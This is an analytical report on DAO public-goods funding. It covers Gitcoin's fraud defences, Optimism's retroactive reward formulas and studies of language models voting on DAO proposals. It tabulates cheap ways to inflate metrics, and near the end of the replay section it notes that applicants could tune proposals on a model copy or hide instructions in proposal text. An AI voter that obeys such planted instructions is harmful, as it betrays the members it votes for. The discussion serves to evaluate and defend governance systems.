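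Keeping the detector secret would make it harder to evade, but would also make its flags harder to contest. Gitcoin let only selected stewards see the records on individual users, to protect personal data and avoid helping attackers. Projects could appeal when reviewers turned them down. They made about 42 appeals in round 14, of which Gitcoin granted ten, refused 22 and passed ten to the hosts of other rounds. The brief reports no appeals by donors whose gifts had stopped counting.

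Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* proposed a store of anonymised data on which outside data scientists could compete to build better models. Competition might improve accuracy, but attackers could study the same data.

### Discounting donors who behave alike

Another approach keeps the accounts but changes the formula so that similar donors count for less. According to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, Gitcoin moved from the pure formula to a "pairwise-bounded" version, which limits what any two donors can add by supporting the same projects, and this reduced the dominance of leading projects by 20–30%. Gitcoin then moved to cluster matching.

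Miller and colleagues designed the cluster version, which Gitcoin introduced in late 2023. It treats each project's donors as a group, and a donor belongs to a group in proportion to the share of her money that went to that project. To calculate a project's match, the formula takes each pair of groups and leaves out anyone who is in both. It adjusts each remaining member's gift to the project for the strength of her membership, adds up the gifts from each group, multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. The match is the sum of these square roots, scaled to the fund as before. Projects get larger matches when their donors otherwise support different projects.

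The effect on a simple attack is drastic. A hundred accounts that donate only to project A all belong to a single group and earn no match. Suppose instead that each account gives 50 cents to A and 50 cents to another project:

| How the 100 accounts use their other 50 cents | A's match under the quadratic rule | A's match under cluster matching |
|---|---|---|
| All give to project B | $4,950 | $0 |
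| Half give to B, half to C | $4,950 | $25 |
| Each gives to a different project | $4,950 | $2,475 |

These are matches before scaling. The last row could describe real donors with varied tastes, or a cheat who had read the formula and spread the accounts' other donations widely. The cheat would have to give half of the $100 to other people's projects. If each account gave those projects only 10 cents, A's match would fall to $891. Cluster matching therefore raises the cost of an attack but cannot distinguish a well-disguised one from genuine broad support.

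It also penalises some donors who honestly agree. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight round managers, one of whom pointed out that donors who had independently followed the same good projects for several rounds lost influence because they chose alike. Half worried that people would take part less, since a donation no longer always raised the match. Even so, all eight thought the new formula divided money better than the old one. Managers used it, alone or blended with the old formula, in 32 of 38 rounds, which handed out about $4 million.

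This is encouraging, but the people who designed the formula also ran the interviews, and eight managers are a small sample. Cluster matching did at least as well as the quadratic rule in the researchers' simulations, but these involved only 25 donors and a single project. The simulations tested what happens when donors care about each other, and none of the simulated donors had fake accounts or tried to exploit the formula.

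Capping each project's share of the fund offers cruder protection. In round 12, Gitcoin set the cap at 2.5%. Ten of 758 projects reached it, and the others shared the $414,000 left over, according to Gitcoin. Encrypting ballots addresses bribery more directly. Gitcoin did this in its 2025 privacy round, so that a person who paid for a vote could not check how the voter had voted.

### Checking applications

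Fake projects are also a problem, because they can attract real donors. In round 14, seven human reviewers checked applications from about 1,100 projects, making more than 3,000 reviews at $3.30 each. More detailed investigations kept an estimated $80,000 of matching money from going to ineligible projects, over 11 times what the investigations cost.

By round 24, in late 2025, a model was being used for part of this job, for the money that Gitcoin planned to divide by Deep Funding, a method based on predictions of expert judgment. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the winning model from an earlier contest picked 80 of 201 candidate software repositories. People then removed 27 of these, about a third, for breaking basic rules, either because nobody had updated the code in the previous three months or because their own descriptions showed that they were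 apps and not infrastructure. The model's builder had trained it to estimate how much a project was worth, not whether it was eligible, so these errors show why a program that ranks applications well can still need a separate check. Gitcoin does not describe the winner as a language model, and it does not say how many good projects the model wrongly left out.

Gitcoin also experimented with AI to help divide the money. DeepGov, a trial of configurable "AI politicians" for round 23, was announced on Gitcoin's forum in April 2025.

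### Quadratic funding's place at Gitcoin in 2026

Round 24 still used quadratic funding, but for a minor part of the budget. Gitcoin lists about $1.8 million in available funding. The two ordinary quadratic rounds had $300,000 of this, about a sixth. The privacy round, which combined quadratic voting with hidden ballots, had another $150,000, and Deep Funding had $350,000.

Those two rounds combined most of the defences Gitcoin had developed. According to Giveth, the donation platform that ran them, donors needed either a score above 50 from Passport's model or more than 15 "stamps", Passport's term for pieces of evidence. Cluster matching then gave less weight to donors with similar giving patterns. About 1,286 people donated $36,657, compared with $95,278 in round 23 earlier that year. On average, each donor directed $233 of matching money, so an account that passed the checks could be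 worth a good deal to a cheat. Organisers of the smaller round found that the money was concentrated on visible tools and that the formula was less effective at identifying deeper infrastructure.

Gitcoin announced the end of the Gitcoin Grants programme in its *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026). It planned to replace the programme in the second quarter with a new scheme that would have monthly campaigns, a coalition of partners and a target of 1:1 matching. The scheme is named after d/acc, a movement that favours technologies for defence and decentralisation. The announcement does not mention quadratic funding.

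Donor numbers had fallen a long way since 2022, but fraud is unlikely to be the main reason. Round 24 had only 78 projects in its ordinary quadratic rounds, compared with 235 in round 23, and the 2022 figures include thousands of fake accounts. Gitcoin's *Transition Stewards Meetings*, notes from the group now reorganising the DAO, blame high spending, weak demand for public-goods funding and a failure to find lasting income. Gitcoin's matching fund still held about $10.2 million in July 2026. The money remains reserved for public goods, but according to the founder's account of the fund, what will count as a public good in 2026 is still to be decided.

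## Optimism's retroactive rewards: from human votes to formulas

A donor in a Gitcoin round often has to guess whether a project will prove useful. Retroactive funding removes some of the guesswork by rewarding work after it is done. Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, held its first such round in 2021. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes Buterin's argument that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". The hope of a reward may also encourage people to start useful work, though they have to support themselves until it arrives.

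The rewards came mostly from a reserve of OP, Optimism's token. Cervone (2024), in *Optimism Retro Funding*, put the total at over 50 million OP by November 2024, with another 800 million planned. Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which measures the use of open-source software and later wrote the programme's formulas.

Optimism gave the decisions to selected voters called badgeholders, or citizens, who had one vote each. Humpy's method at Compound would not have worked here, because buying tokens bought no say over the grants. The organisers kept changing what the citizens voted on:

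| Round | What people voted on | Size | How votes became grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Projects | 24 voters | Square roots of voters' allocations, added up |
| 2 (2023) | Projects | About 200 projects | Mean allocation |
| 3 (2023) | Projects | Over 600 projects | Median allocation, for projects with at least 17 votes |
| 4 (2024) | Metrics | 108 voters, 230 projects | Median, with a maximum and a minimum grant |
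| 5 (2024) | Projects, grouped by field | 20–30 projects per voter | Median allocation |
| Season 7 (2025) | Algorithms | Two programmes of up to 8 million OP each | A published formula |

### People judge projects one by one

The first voters could not tell how much more one project had contributed than another, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. In Round 2 they had to name an amount for each of about 200 projects, with so little guidance that they shared home-made spreadsheets.

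Round 2 averaged these amounts, which gave voters a reason to exaggerate. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two voters and two projects. One voter wants the first project to have 75% of the money, and the other wants it to have nothing, so it gets 37.5%. If the first voter claims to want 100%, the project gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wanted.

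Round 3 used the median, which is harder for one voter to move. If five voters give a project 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 45%, the mean is 10% but the median is 1%. However, a project needed 17 votes to receive anything, so the 17th vote could be worth a whole grant. Borderline projects campaigned for that vote. Briman and colleagues studied four rounds and show that voters could sometimes gain by misreporting their views under the rules of each one.

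The size of Round 3 was a bigger problem. Voters spent an average of 16 hours on it and still struggled to tell weak projects from good but little-known ones. Optimism concluded that the round was too broad and that applicants' claims about their impact were not comparable. Voters also chose which applications to read, so some projects might get very few reviews.

### Round 4: people choose what to measure

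Optimism narrowed Round 4 to applications running on its own and related networks, which it calls the Superchain. Voters chose among 16 metrics, such as the number of new users or the fees users paid, and gave a weight to each one they chose. Open Source Observer's *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (2024) explains that the ballots produced a weighting function that applied equally to all of the roughly 200 projects. The round paid out 10 million OP, with a minimum of 1,000 and a maximum of 500,000 per project.

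Voting time fell to two hours on average. In a survey described in *Retro Funding 4*, the organisers' review, 71% of the voters who replied thought the metrics measured impact more accurately than individual project reviews had. About 70% of the money went to the top fifth of applicants. The average grant was about 43,000 OP, but the median was 13,000.

Four of the metrics voters could choose from were also available on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in use adds the same amount to the score. If a project with 1,000 transactions scores 3, one with 10,000 scores 4, only a third more. The organisers found that voters had not clearly understood this. Voters could also see how each project did on each metric, and some pointed out that this let them pick the metrics that favoured the projects they liked.

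In Round 5, voters again judged projects, this time the software behind Optimism's networks. Optimism grouped voters by expertise and gave each group one category. The grants were nearly equal, and voters felt the best projects had received too little.

### Season 7: people choose an algorithm

In 2025 Optimism divided the programme into Onchain Builders, for applications, and Dev Tooling, for the software developers use to build them. It began paying monthly, after Cervone argued that one round a year in each field was too slow for the organisers to learn what was working. Citizens now chose among ready-made algorithms, which applied ordinary arithmetic to public data and involved no AI.

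Citizens chose among three options for Onchain Builders in a ballot that Cervone posted. Superscale favoured projects that already had many users, Acceleratooor favoured fast growth and Goldilocks favoured steady use. In the parallel vote on developer tools, citizens could approve more than one algorithm, and 22 approvals, or about 15% of citizens, were enough to choose the formula if at least 44 citizens took part.

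All three Onchain Builders algorithms followed the same steps, which Open Source Observer's *S7* sets out:

1. **Check eligibility.** Over the previous 180 days, a project needs at least 1,000 successful transactions, 420 separate addresses using it and 10 days of activity.
2. **Measure use.** The inputs are the value of users' deposits, the number of transactions, the fees paid on them and the number of monthly users. If a transaction passes through several projects, the one that the user called directly gets half the credit and the others share the rest.
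3. **Compare two periods.** Each measure produces three figures. Adoption is this period's value, growth is the increase since the last period (or zero if it fell), and retention is the smaller of the two values.
4. **Put the figures on one scale.** The lowest project on each figure gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the others fall in between.
5. **Apply the weights.** The algorithm multiplies each scaled figure by a weight for the measure and a weight for adoption, growth or retention.
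6. **Combine the results.** It squares the weighted figures, averages the squares and takes the square root.
7. **Pay.** A project's share of all the scores is its share of the pool. The Optimism Foundation, which runs the programme, can set a maximum and a minimum reward and pass the difference to projects in the middle.

The sixth step favours "spiky" projects that do well on only one measure, although Open Source Observer describes it as a mild penalty for them. Because the step squares the figures, a project with 1 and 0 scores 0.71, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5. A simple average would give both 0.5.

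### How a change of weight moves money

Open Source Observer illustrates the third step with two projects. Project A's monthly transactions rise from 10,000 to 15,000, while project B's fall from 15,000 to 10,000. If they share 100,000 OP, only transactions count, and the scales run up to 20,000 for adoption and retention and 10,000 for growth, then A's scaled figures are 0.75 for adoption, 0.5 for growth and 0.5 for retention, and B's are 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

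The weights below are invented for the example:

| Weights (adoption, growth, retention) | A's score | B's score | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.202 | 0.082 | 71,200 OP | 28,800 OP |
| Retention first (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.202 | 0.183 | 52,500 OP | 47,500 OP |

Changing the weights moves 18,700 OP from A to B, though neither project has done anything differently. A's score stays the same because its growth and retention figures are equal. B's score rises because it kept two thirds of its transactions, and retention counts for more under the second set of weights.

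A cap can matter almost as much. If the Foundation set a maximum of 60,000 OP, A would lose 11,200 OP to B under the growth-first weights. Citizens voted on the weights but not on the caps.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. A thousand transactions may be good evidence that people find an application useful, but not if the application's owner can earn money by making them.

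Retroactive funding offers some protection against gaming when people choose the measure after the work is done. The activity that Round 4 rewarded had ended by 31 May 2024, and voting on the metrics began on 27 June, so builders could guess which metrics would matter but could not be sure. Season 7 had much less of this protection because builders knew the formula and were paid each month. They liked the predictability, but it would have been just as useful to anyone trying to cheat.

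The cost of cheating depends on the measure. In early 2025, the roughly 450 builders that Open Source Observer was tracking accounted for about 64 million transactions and 1,686 ether in fees. That is about 0.000026 ether per transaction, or 8 cents if ether costs $3,000.

| Measure | How to inflate it | Cost to the cheat | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Run a program that uses the project's own contracts | About 8 cents each, probably less for simple ones | Minimum numbers of addresses and active days |
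| Fees | Pay more fees on one's own transactions | The full amount of the fees | The cost itself |
| Deposits | Deposit one's own money and withdraw it later | Lost interest, about $4,200 a month on $1 million at 5% a year | Average over the period instead of a single day's balance |
| Users | Open more accounts | The time and expense of each account | Low weight |
| Stars on GitHub | Ask for them or buy them | Usually little | Other measures, such as use by established projects |

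In the example above, B could make 5,000 fake transactions to get back to 15,000, at a cost of about $400. Under the retention-first weights, its reward would rise from 47,500 to about 57,500 OP, a gain of about $10,000 at $1 per OP. In a real round, much larger projects would set the scales, so 5,000 transactions would earn far less. But passing the eligibility test would still be cheap, because a thousand transactions cost about $80 and one person can create 420 addresses.

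Growth is an especially easy metric to game because a fall carries no penalty. A project that alternates between 10,000 and 20,000 transactions a month records growth of 10,000 every second month, while one with a steady 15,000 records none. Giving retention more weight, as Goldilocks did, makes this trick less profitable.

Ten of Round 4's 16 metrics relied on a model meant to identify addresses belonging to real people. Some voters complained that it excluded genuine users, and others that it let in bots. The organisers' review records these complaints but doesn't estimate how much activity was fake. Newer wallets made the task harder by creating a new address for each application, and a real user's new address looks much like a bot's. For Season 7, Open Source Observer counted accounts on Farcaster, a social network whose members can link their blockchain addresses. One voter objected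 that this encouraged people to use a single address for everything, which reduced their privacy and security.

The evidence is better on Round 4's bonus for open-source projects, which 80% of ballots included. To qualify, a project needed a public code repository with an open-source licence. An audit of the 94 projects that qualified found 20 problems. Thirteen projects had files with conflicting licences, five had not published what outsiders needed to check that the code matched the running program, and two had left out part of their code. These may have been honest mistakes, but the bonus rewarded having a licence file, when voters wanted to reward open code. The organisers judged that auditing every project would be impractical at scale, and they dropped the bonus in Season 7.

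People's votes can create the same kind of target. In Round 5, many voters wanted to give every useful project something but hesitated to give any project more than 10%. Cervone roughly recalls that the median vote was 1–2% for a small project and 3–5% for a large one, so a team that split one large project into five small ones could expect 5–10%.

Some responses to an incentive are welcome. The makers of CodeTracer, a debugging tool, planned its open-source release around Optimism's programme. In a reply to Cervone's *Retro Funding S7*, they reported nearly 1,000 GitHub stars in two weeks. Another reply warned that stars should not count because they are easy to manipulate. Both replies could be right, since some tools may earn their stars through real enthusiasm while others buy them.

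The Dev Tooling algorithms reduced this risk by starting from applications that people already used. They followed a dependency graph, a map of which software relies on which other software, and passed credit from the applications to the tools. A hundred fake applications would add little to a tool's score if nobody used them. During the season, Open Source Observer refined the weights on these links and improved its coverage of the newer wallets, but *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* still calls measuring the quality of activity an open research problem.

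### Public formulas and learned models

Anyone could inspect Season 7's code and data. An applicant who thought her reward was too low could recalculate it, and a critic could find the mistake in the description of the sixth step. Before spending anything, a cheat could also run the code with different inputs to find out which one was cheapest to inflate.

A learned model gets its weights from examples, as the models in Deep Funding do from human judgments. Nobody chooses each weight, and even the model's builder may not know why it gave a particular score. This may make the next payment harder to predict, but it also makes it harder to contest an unfair one. Secrecy only partly protects against cheating, because a cheat who sees enough scores can learn which changes raise them.

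In late 2024, Cervone proposed a middle option in which a formula would suggest grants, experts would adjust them, and the organisers would then revise the formula to match the experts more closely. He compared this with the way developers train AI models on people's ratings, but he wanted to keep inputs that experts could read and change. Frequent revision would give cheats less time to exploit a weakness. But Season 7's builders wanted stable rules, and large changes to the formula made the rewards harder to rely on.

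### Did the formulas judge better?

The best test would compare how experts and a formula separately assess the same projects. Optimism's evidence is less direct. The 71% who preferred metrics in Round 4 were voters judging a method they had just used, and they rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.8 out of 7.

Round 5 compared expert voters with non-experts. According to Cervone's notes, the two groups chose different projects and divided the money differently, and about 80% of the voters surveyed preferred the experts' allocation after seeing both. When a reader asked for the evidence behind his conclusions, Cervone replied that he did not have the raw survey results. Another citizen complained that the organisers had discouraged discussion between citizens and guest voters. If so, the comparison shows how non-experts vote without advice, and they might have done better with it.

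Cervone concluded that people can tell which of two projects is more valuable but struggle to say by how much. Data can cover everything countable but misses quality. This bias toward what can be counted affected who could take part in Season 7. One team had spent two years building software on Optimism, but its programs had few users and transactions, and it wondered whether to apply. The projects that scored best in trial runs included Aave and Aerodrome, large financial services that can earn money from their users. A voter argued that the formula should subtract such revenue so that projects with no way to charge would get more.

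Briman and colleagues tested voting rules on simulated ballots, which they built by mixing a "true" allocation with random variation. The rules from Rounds 1 and 2 came closest to that allocation. These results show how well each rule removes noise, but cannot show whether real voters or formulas identify valuable work. The researchers recommended a different median rule that makes it harder for one voter to shift the result, though they expected the practical gain to be modest.

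There is also little proof that the money achieved its purpose. Cervone wrote in 2024 that the data did not yet show better outcomes from retroactive funding. Open Source Observer later reported that deposits across Optimism's networks rose by $417 million in the first half of 2025, while those at Arbitrum, a rival, fell by $580 million. Funded projects grew while unfunded ones shrank. But the formula paid projects for having and gaining deposits, so funded projects would tend to look better even if the grants had no effect. Many of the funded projects also received other grants at the same time.

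Over the same six months, Optimism earned 3,177 ether and paid builders the equivalent of 2,713. In the comparable period for Round 4, it had earned 3,258 and paid 5,820. Open Source Observer, which maintained the algorithms, presents this as a better return. But grants fell by more than half while income fell by only 2%, which could also mean that the earlier grants had brought in little extra income.

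### From choosing formulas to a pause

By July 2025 the Onchain Builders programme had awarded 6.6 million OP to 200 of 325 applicants. Optimism was satisfied with the algorithms but not with the votes on them. Citizens found the choices too abstract, and many picked whichever algorithm did most for their favourite projects, as some had feared in Round 4. From Season 8, Open Source Observer maintained the algorithms with oversight from the Foundation, and citizens voted only on budgets and scope. Open Source Observer's data lead had said in *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process* that the organisation did not want to be the only provider.

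The budget soon shrank. A draft of 7 July 2025 proposed 87 million OP for two seasons, according to *Optimism Gov Summary*. A revised version proposed 20 million for one season, including 8 million for Onchain Builders. The proposal that passed on 30 July gave Onchain Builders up to 1.35 million. This type of proposal needs no votes in favour and passes unless enough people object. Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records 137 objections, from 13.7% of the citizens who represented users.

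In January 2026 Optimism paused the whole programme for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) says that it needed to concentrate on its core software and on business customers. It also says that coordinating many separate teams had been inefficient and had not made Optimism more decentralised in the ways that mattered. It does not cite the formulas as a reason for the pause. About 775 million OP remained in reserve, and the Foundation said it might propose using some or all of it for other purposes.

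Season 9 ended on 3 June, according to the schedule reported by the research group L2BEAT. That day, the organisers suspended the citizens' chamber indefinitely, citing low and falling participation among other reasons. *Governance Update #12* also announced that the Foundation would ask to take over management of the treasury.

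## A language model replays 3,383 DAO votes

Optimism suspended its citizens' chamber partly because too few citizens took part. In principle, an AI could fill that gap by voting as the absent members would have. In October 2025, Capponi and colleagues published a test of this idea using a system they call DAO-AI. They gave a language model 3,383 proposals that eight DAOs had already voted on, asked it to choose an option on each, and compared its choices with the actual results.

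### How the replay worked

The eight DAOs were Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura, which run financial services or the networks such services use. Just over half of the proposals came from the trading service Balancer and from Aura, which is built on top of it.

Few of the proposals resembled the developer's request for $50,000. The largest category, at 23%, was proposals to change the settings of trading and lending services. Funding proposals made up 14% and treasury management 7%. Capponi and colleagues do not break down the model's performance by category, so its record on funding requests alone is unknown.

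For each proposal, four software tools collected material for the model, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap one from OpenAI:

- *The proposal and its votes.* This included the text, the options, the dates and the votes cast, with the voting power behind each.
- *The forum debate.* The tool turned members' comments into scores for how favourable they were.
- *The course of the vote.* The tool recorded which option led in each quarter of the voting period and whether support had jumped suddenly.
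- *The market.* The tool measured changes in the price of the DAO's token and in users' deposits, from three days before the vote to three days after.

The prompt required the model to choose the one option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth and to justify its choice. The model had to look up similar past proposals and count a later fall in price or deposits as a failure. It could treat the running tally as one piece of evidence but had to choose independently. If it departed from the leading option, it had to assume that its advice served the organisation's lasting benefit, so its justification is weak evidence that it had a good reason to disagree.

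Capponi and colleagues measured agreement in several ways. The simplest is the match rate, the share of proposals on which the model picked the option that won. Two others measure how many voters, or how much voting power, were on the model's side:

token-weighted agreement = voting power cast for the model's choice ÷ all voting power cast

headcount agreement = voters who made the model's choice ÷ all voters

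Suppose one holder with 640 tokens votes "no" and nine holders with 40 tokens each vote "yes". "No" wins by 640 to 360. A model that picks "no" matches the result and scores 64% on token-weighted agreement and 10% on headcount agreement. If it picks "yes", it misses the result and scores 36% and 90%.

The researchers scored each human voter by how often they picked the winning option, and compared the median voter's score with the model's average token-weighted agreement. This comparison disadvantages the model because the winning side held 94% of the voting power on average. A model that picked every winner would score only 94%, while a person who did the same would score 100%.

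### 92.5% against 76.6%

The model matched 92.5% of the results. People who had voted on at least five proposals matched 76.6% on average. The two rates cover different sets of proposals, because the model voted on all of them while people chose when to vote. The human average also gives someone who voted on five disputed proposals as much weight as someone who voted on hundreds of routine ones.

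The researchers' breakdown by type of decision allows a fairer comparison:

| Type of decision | Proposals | People's match | Model's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting each row by its number of proposals leaves the model's match at 92.5% but raises people's to 88.1%, so the model's lead shrinks from 16 percentage points to about four. The lead almost disappears on average token-weighted agreement, which is 91.2% for the model and 90.8% for people.

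Most of the proposals were also easy to predict. In three quarters of all proposals, the winning side had at least 98% of the voting power. Only 156 (under 5%) counted as contested, meaning that the winning side held at most 60%. The model matched 54.2% of these and about 94% of the other 3,227.

Because there were only 156 contested ballots, the model's match rate has a wide uncertainty range, roughly 46% to 62%. On the contested ballots with two options, the model matched 58.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its advantage over typical voters under these stricter conditions, but they don't report a match rate for people on the contested ballots.

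The winning options in this group had 37.4% of the voting power on average, while the options the model chose had 45.3%. That cannot happen if the option with the most votes always wins. One possible explanation is that some popular proposals fell short of the quorum, which made the official result a rejection that hardly anyone voted for. In the period covered by *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), for example, a proposal in Uniswap's final vote needed 40 million votes as well as a majority. If the researchers recorded failed quorums as rejections, some of the "contested" ballots were lopsided votes with low turnout, and the 54.2% partly measures how well the model guessed turnout.

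### What always voting yes would score

Capponi and colleagues do not report how often approving every proposal would have matched the actual results. It probably would have done well, since few hopeless proposals reach a vote. Balietti and colleagues cite research in which Compound proposals received an average of 88.6% of votes in favour, with a median of 97.7%. In data from 2023, *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* found that 76% of Aave's proposals and two thirds of Uniswap's passed with majorities of at least 99%.

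The breakdown above might supply the missing figure, but its labels are ambiguous. According to a note in the study, "change" describes what the proposal called for, but the heading of a related table refers to the direction of the decision. If the label describes what the DAO decided, approving every two-option proposal would have matched 2,553 of 2,951 results, or 86.5%. The model matched 94.3%, or about 230 more results.

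On that reading, the model did more than approve every proposal. It recognised about 254 of the 398 rejections, but missed 23 approvals. It also missed 144 rejections, over a third of them. Missing a rejection is more dangerous than missing an approval when a proposal asks for money, though people did slightly worse on the same ballots. If the label instead describes the proposal's content, the study does not give enough information to calculate the baseline.

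A model may also have its own tendency to approve. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) put 47 proposals to several models whose only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B, voted for all but four, and the smaller Llama3-8B voted for all but one. The paper does not describe testing GPT-4o-mini, and it used parliamentary bills rather than treasury proposals. Still, a model with this tendency would match most DAO results even if it ignored the proposals' merits.

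### What the model could see or remember

In the main run, the model could see how the vote was going. Near the end of a ballot, copying the leading option would match almost every result, so a high score in this run is weak evidence of judgment. The model also received several statistics on the course of the vote that were calculated from the winner's final total, and market data that extended three days past the vote. The prompt describes the task as blind to the outcome, but the study does not explain how these inputs fit with that.

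A second run partly addresses this problem by withholding the current debate and tally. The model saw only the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past proposals. It still matched 91.7%, so it was not simply copying the leading option. Its choice differed between the two runs on only 134 proposals, and seeing the debate and tally gained it a net 26 matches.

Snapshot ballots and forum debates are public, so GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included the results of older votes. Those results could have influenced its answers even though the prompt left out the tally. A cleaner test would use only proposals made after the training data ended, but Capponi and colleagues do not report results for such a group.

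The proposer's reputation is a more legitimate clue, but it raises a different problem because a model can match many results just by backing well-regarded members. Balietti and colleagues found that an option expressing approval received a share of voting power 27.1 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Among proposals whose author had voted, the advantage fell to 7.7 points, which suggests that much of voters' apparent preference for approval is associated with the author's own support.

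### Whether the decisions were good

A match means that the model picked the winning option, which can be a bad choice. A model would have scored a match by voting for the theft at Beanstalk or for the transfer to Humpy's group at Compound. The model was instructed to make an independent judgment about growth, but the match rate counts every disagreement with the DAO as an error, even if the model was right.

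Capponi and colleagues also argue that the model's choices were economically valid, based on whether the token's price and users' deposits rose after the decisions it endorsed. They report that the price rose after 46–52% of these decisions, but this range leaves out the smallest group, the 71 no-change decisions with several options, where the price rose after only 32%. Weighted by group size, the price rose after about 47% of the decisions the model endorsed and 46% of those the DAOs made. Deposits rose after about half of the decisions for both the model and the DAOs.

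The figures for the model and the DAOs were bound to be similar, because the two made the same decision in 92.5% of cases. The cases where they disagreed are more interesting, but the market reacted only to the DAO's decision. If members rejected a proposal that the model supported and the token fell, nobody can observe how the price would have moved if the proposal had passed.

It is also unclear whether 47% is high or low, because the researchers didn't compare it with ordinary periods in which the DAO decided nothing. Most routine changes are probably too small to move a token's price within three days. If the model had access to prices from after the vote, those prices also can't serve as an independent check on its choices. Capponi and colleagues call their work preliminary and propose a later study to estimate the economic effect of adopting an AI voter.

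Growth is also a doubtful goal for public-goods funding. The developer's software library could be useful without raising the price of any token, so a model instructed to maximise growth may reject the request. Members who wanted to fund the library would need to give the model a different instruction.

The goal probably matters most when members disagree. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, 2026) reports that models asked to serve people's long-term interests can support well-understood policies, but are biased towards their own default positions on topics without clear agreement. On a contested ballot, an instruction to promote long-term growth could therefore give extra weight to the model's existing opinions.

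### Stronger models agreed less

*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) replays 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. The method breaks each decision into criteria, such as technical feasibility or fit with the DAO's mission, and gives each criterion a weight. The model scores "yes" and "no" from 0 to 100 on every criterion, and the option with the higher weighted total wins.

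They tried three OpenAI models, which they list as GPT-4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. PowerDAO had approved 70 of the proposals and rejected 32, so the scores of two rules that involve no judgment are easy to add:

| Model or rule | Match | Rejected proposals it approved | Approved proposals it rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 20 | 14 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 8 | 38 | 118 |
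| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 3 | 46 | 76 |
| Always approve | 68.6% | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Always reject | 31.4% | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Always voting yes would have matched PowerDAO more often than any of the models did. The newer models did worse because they rejected far more proposals. Jansen and Verdot argue that this caution could be useful, since approving a bad proposal may do more harm than refusing a good one. The last column uses their formula, which weights a wrong approval ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection. GPT-5 has the lowest (best) score of the three models, but rejecting every proposal would score even lower.

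GPT-5's approvals were still somewhat informative. PowerDAO had approved 24 of the 27 proposals that GPT-5 approved, or 89%, compared with 69% of all proposals. The model might therefore be useful for drawing up a shortlist, though it would be a poor substitute for the vote. GPT-5 also rejected 46 proposals that PowerDAO had approved. These rejections could be errors, or cases in which GPT-5 was stricter than the members for good reason, and we can't tell which from PowerDAO's records of who won.

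The 92.5% and 52% results come from tests with different DAOs, prompts and supplied information, so the gap between them does not show that GPT-4o-mini judges better than GPT-5. Jansen and Verdot also cite an earlier case study that found about 97% alignment with past decisions. A reader cannot tell whether 97% is impressive without knowing how many of those proposals passed.

Changing only the wording of a prompt can change how a model votes. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist instructed a model, Claude Sonnet 4, to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. With the right prompt, its votes matched ISS's recommendations on over 90% of 35 shareholder proposals. The match rate shifted noticeably when the prompt stressed "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability" instead. Whoever writes an AI voter's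 instructions has some control over its votes, so a DAO would need to decide who writes them and how members can object.

No published study appears to have repeated the DAO-AI test on the same eight DAOs with a 2026 model. Xia and colleagues, in a 2026 survey, still described the research on AI in blockchain governance as isolated studies. There is also little experience with AI casting live votes, although AI agents voted at Arbitrum, one of the eight DAOs, until their one-year delegation lapsed around September 2025.

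Neither DAO replay tested the models against proposals written to deceive them. The people who wrote the proposals were trying to persuade other people, and presumably didn't know that a model would later vote on them. Once a model's vote counts, an applicant can test different wordings on a copy of the model and post the version most likely to win its vote, or hide instructions in the text.

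## Personal AI delegates that vote for members

The replays tested whether a model could predict a whole DAO's decision. A personal delegate should instead vote as its owner would after reading the proposal. Two members' delegates should therefore disagree whenever their owners would, and a delegate that votes with the winning majority against its owner's wishes has failed.

### Two designs, little deployed

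The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, plans to introduce AI voters in three stages. The first stage is chatbots that explain proposals but don't vote. In the second, each AI delegate votes for a large group of members. In the third, every member gets a "digital twin", a delegate that learns that person's views. The second stage is arguably the riskiest, because one delegate's mistake affects a whole group's votes.

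By late 2026 there was no public sign that NEAR had reached the second stage. In an early update, House of Stake, the DAO that governs NEAR's economic policy, reported that a contributor was studying its contracts to build an assistant that might help members delegate their votes and review proposals. When it later announced a research partnership with Stanford's OpenLab, House of Stake said it was "actively developing verifiable AI delegates", meaning that members could check whether the delegates stayed within set limits. But its plan for April to December 2026 covers budgets, treasury management and a faster way to handle proposals, and does not mention AI delegates.

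The same plan paused a scheme in which a committee endorsed human delegates. Of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote, only 139 had delegated to someone else, and 56 of those had chosen an endorsed delegate. House of Stake concluded that people who lock their tokens tend to want direct influence. A digital twin might suit them, since it leaves the vote with its owner. But a twin would need to attract the holders who never locked any tokens, and these figures don't show what those holders want.

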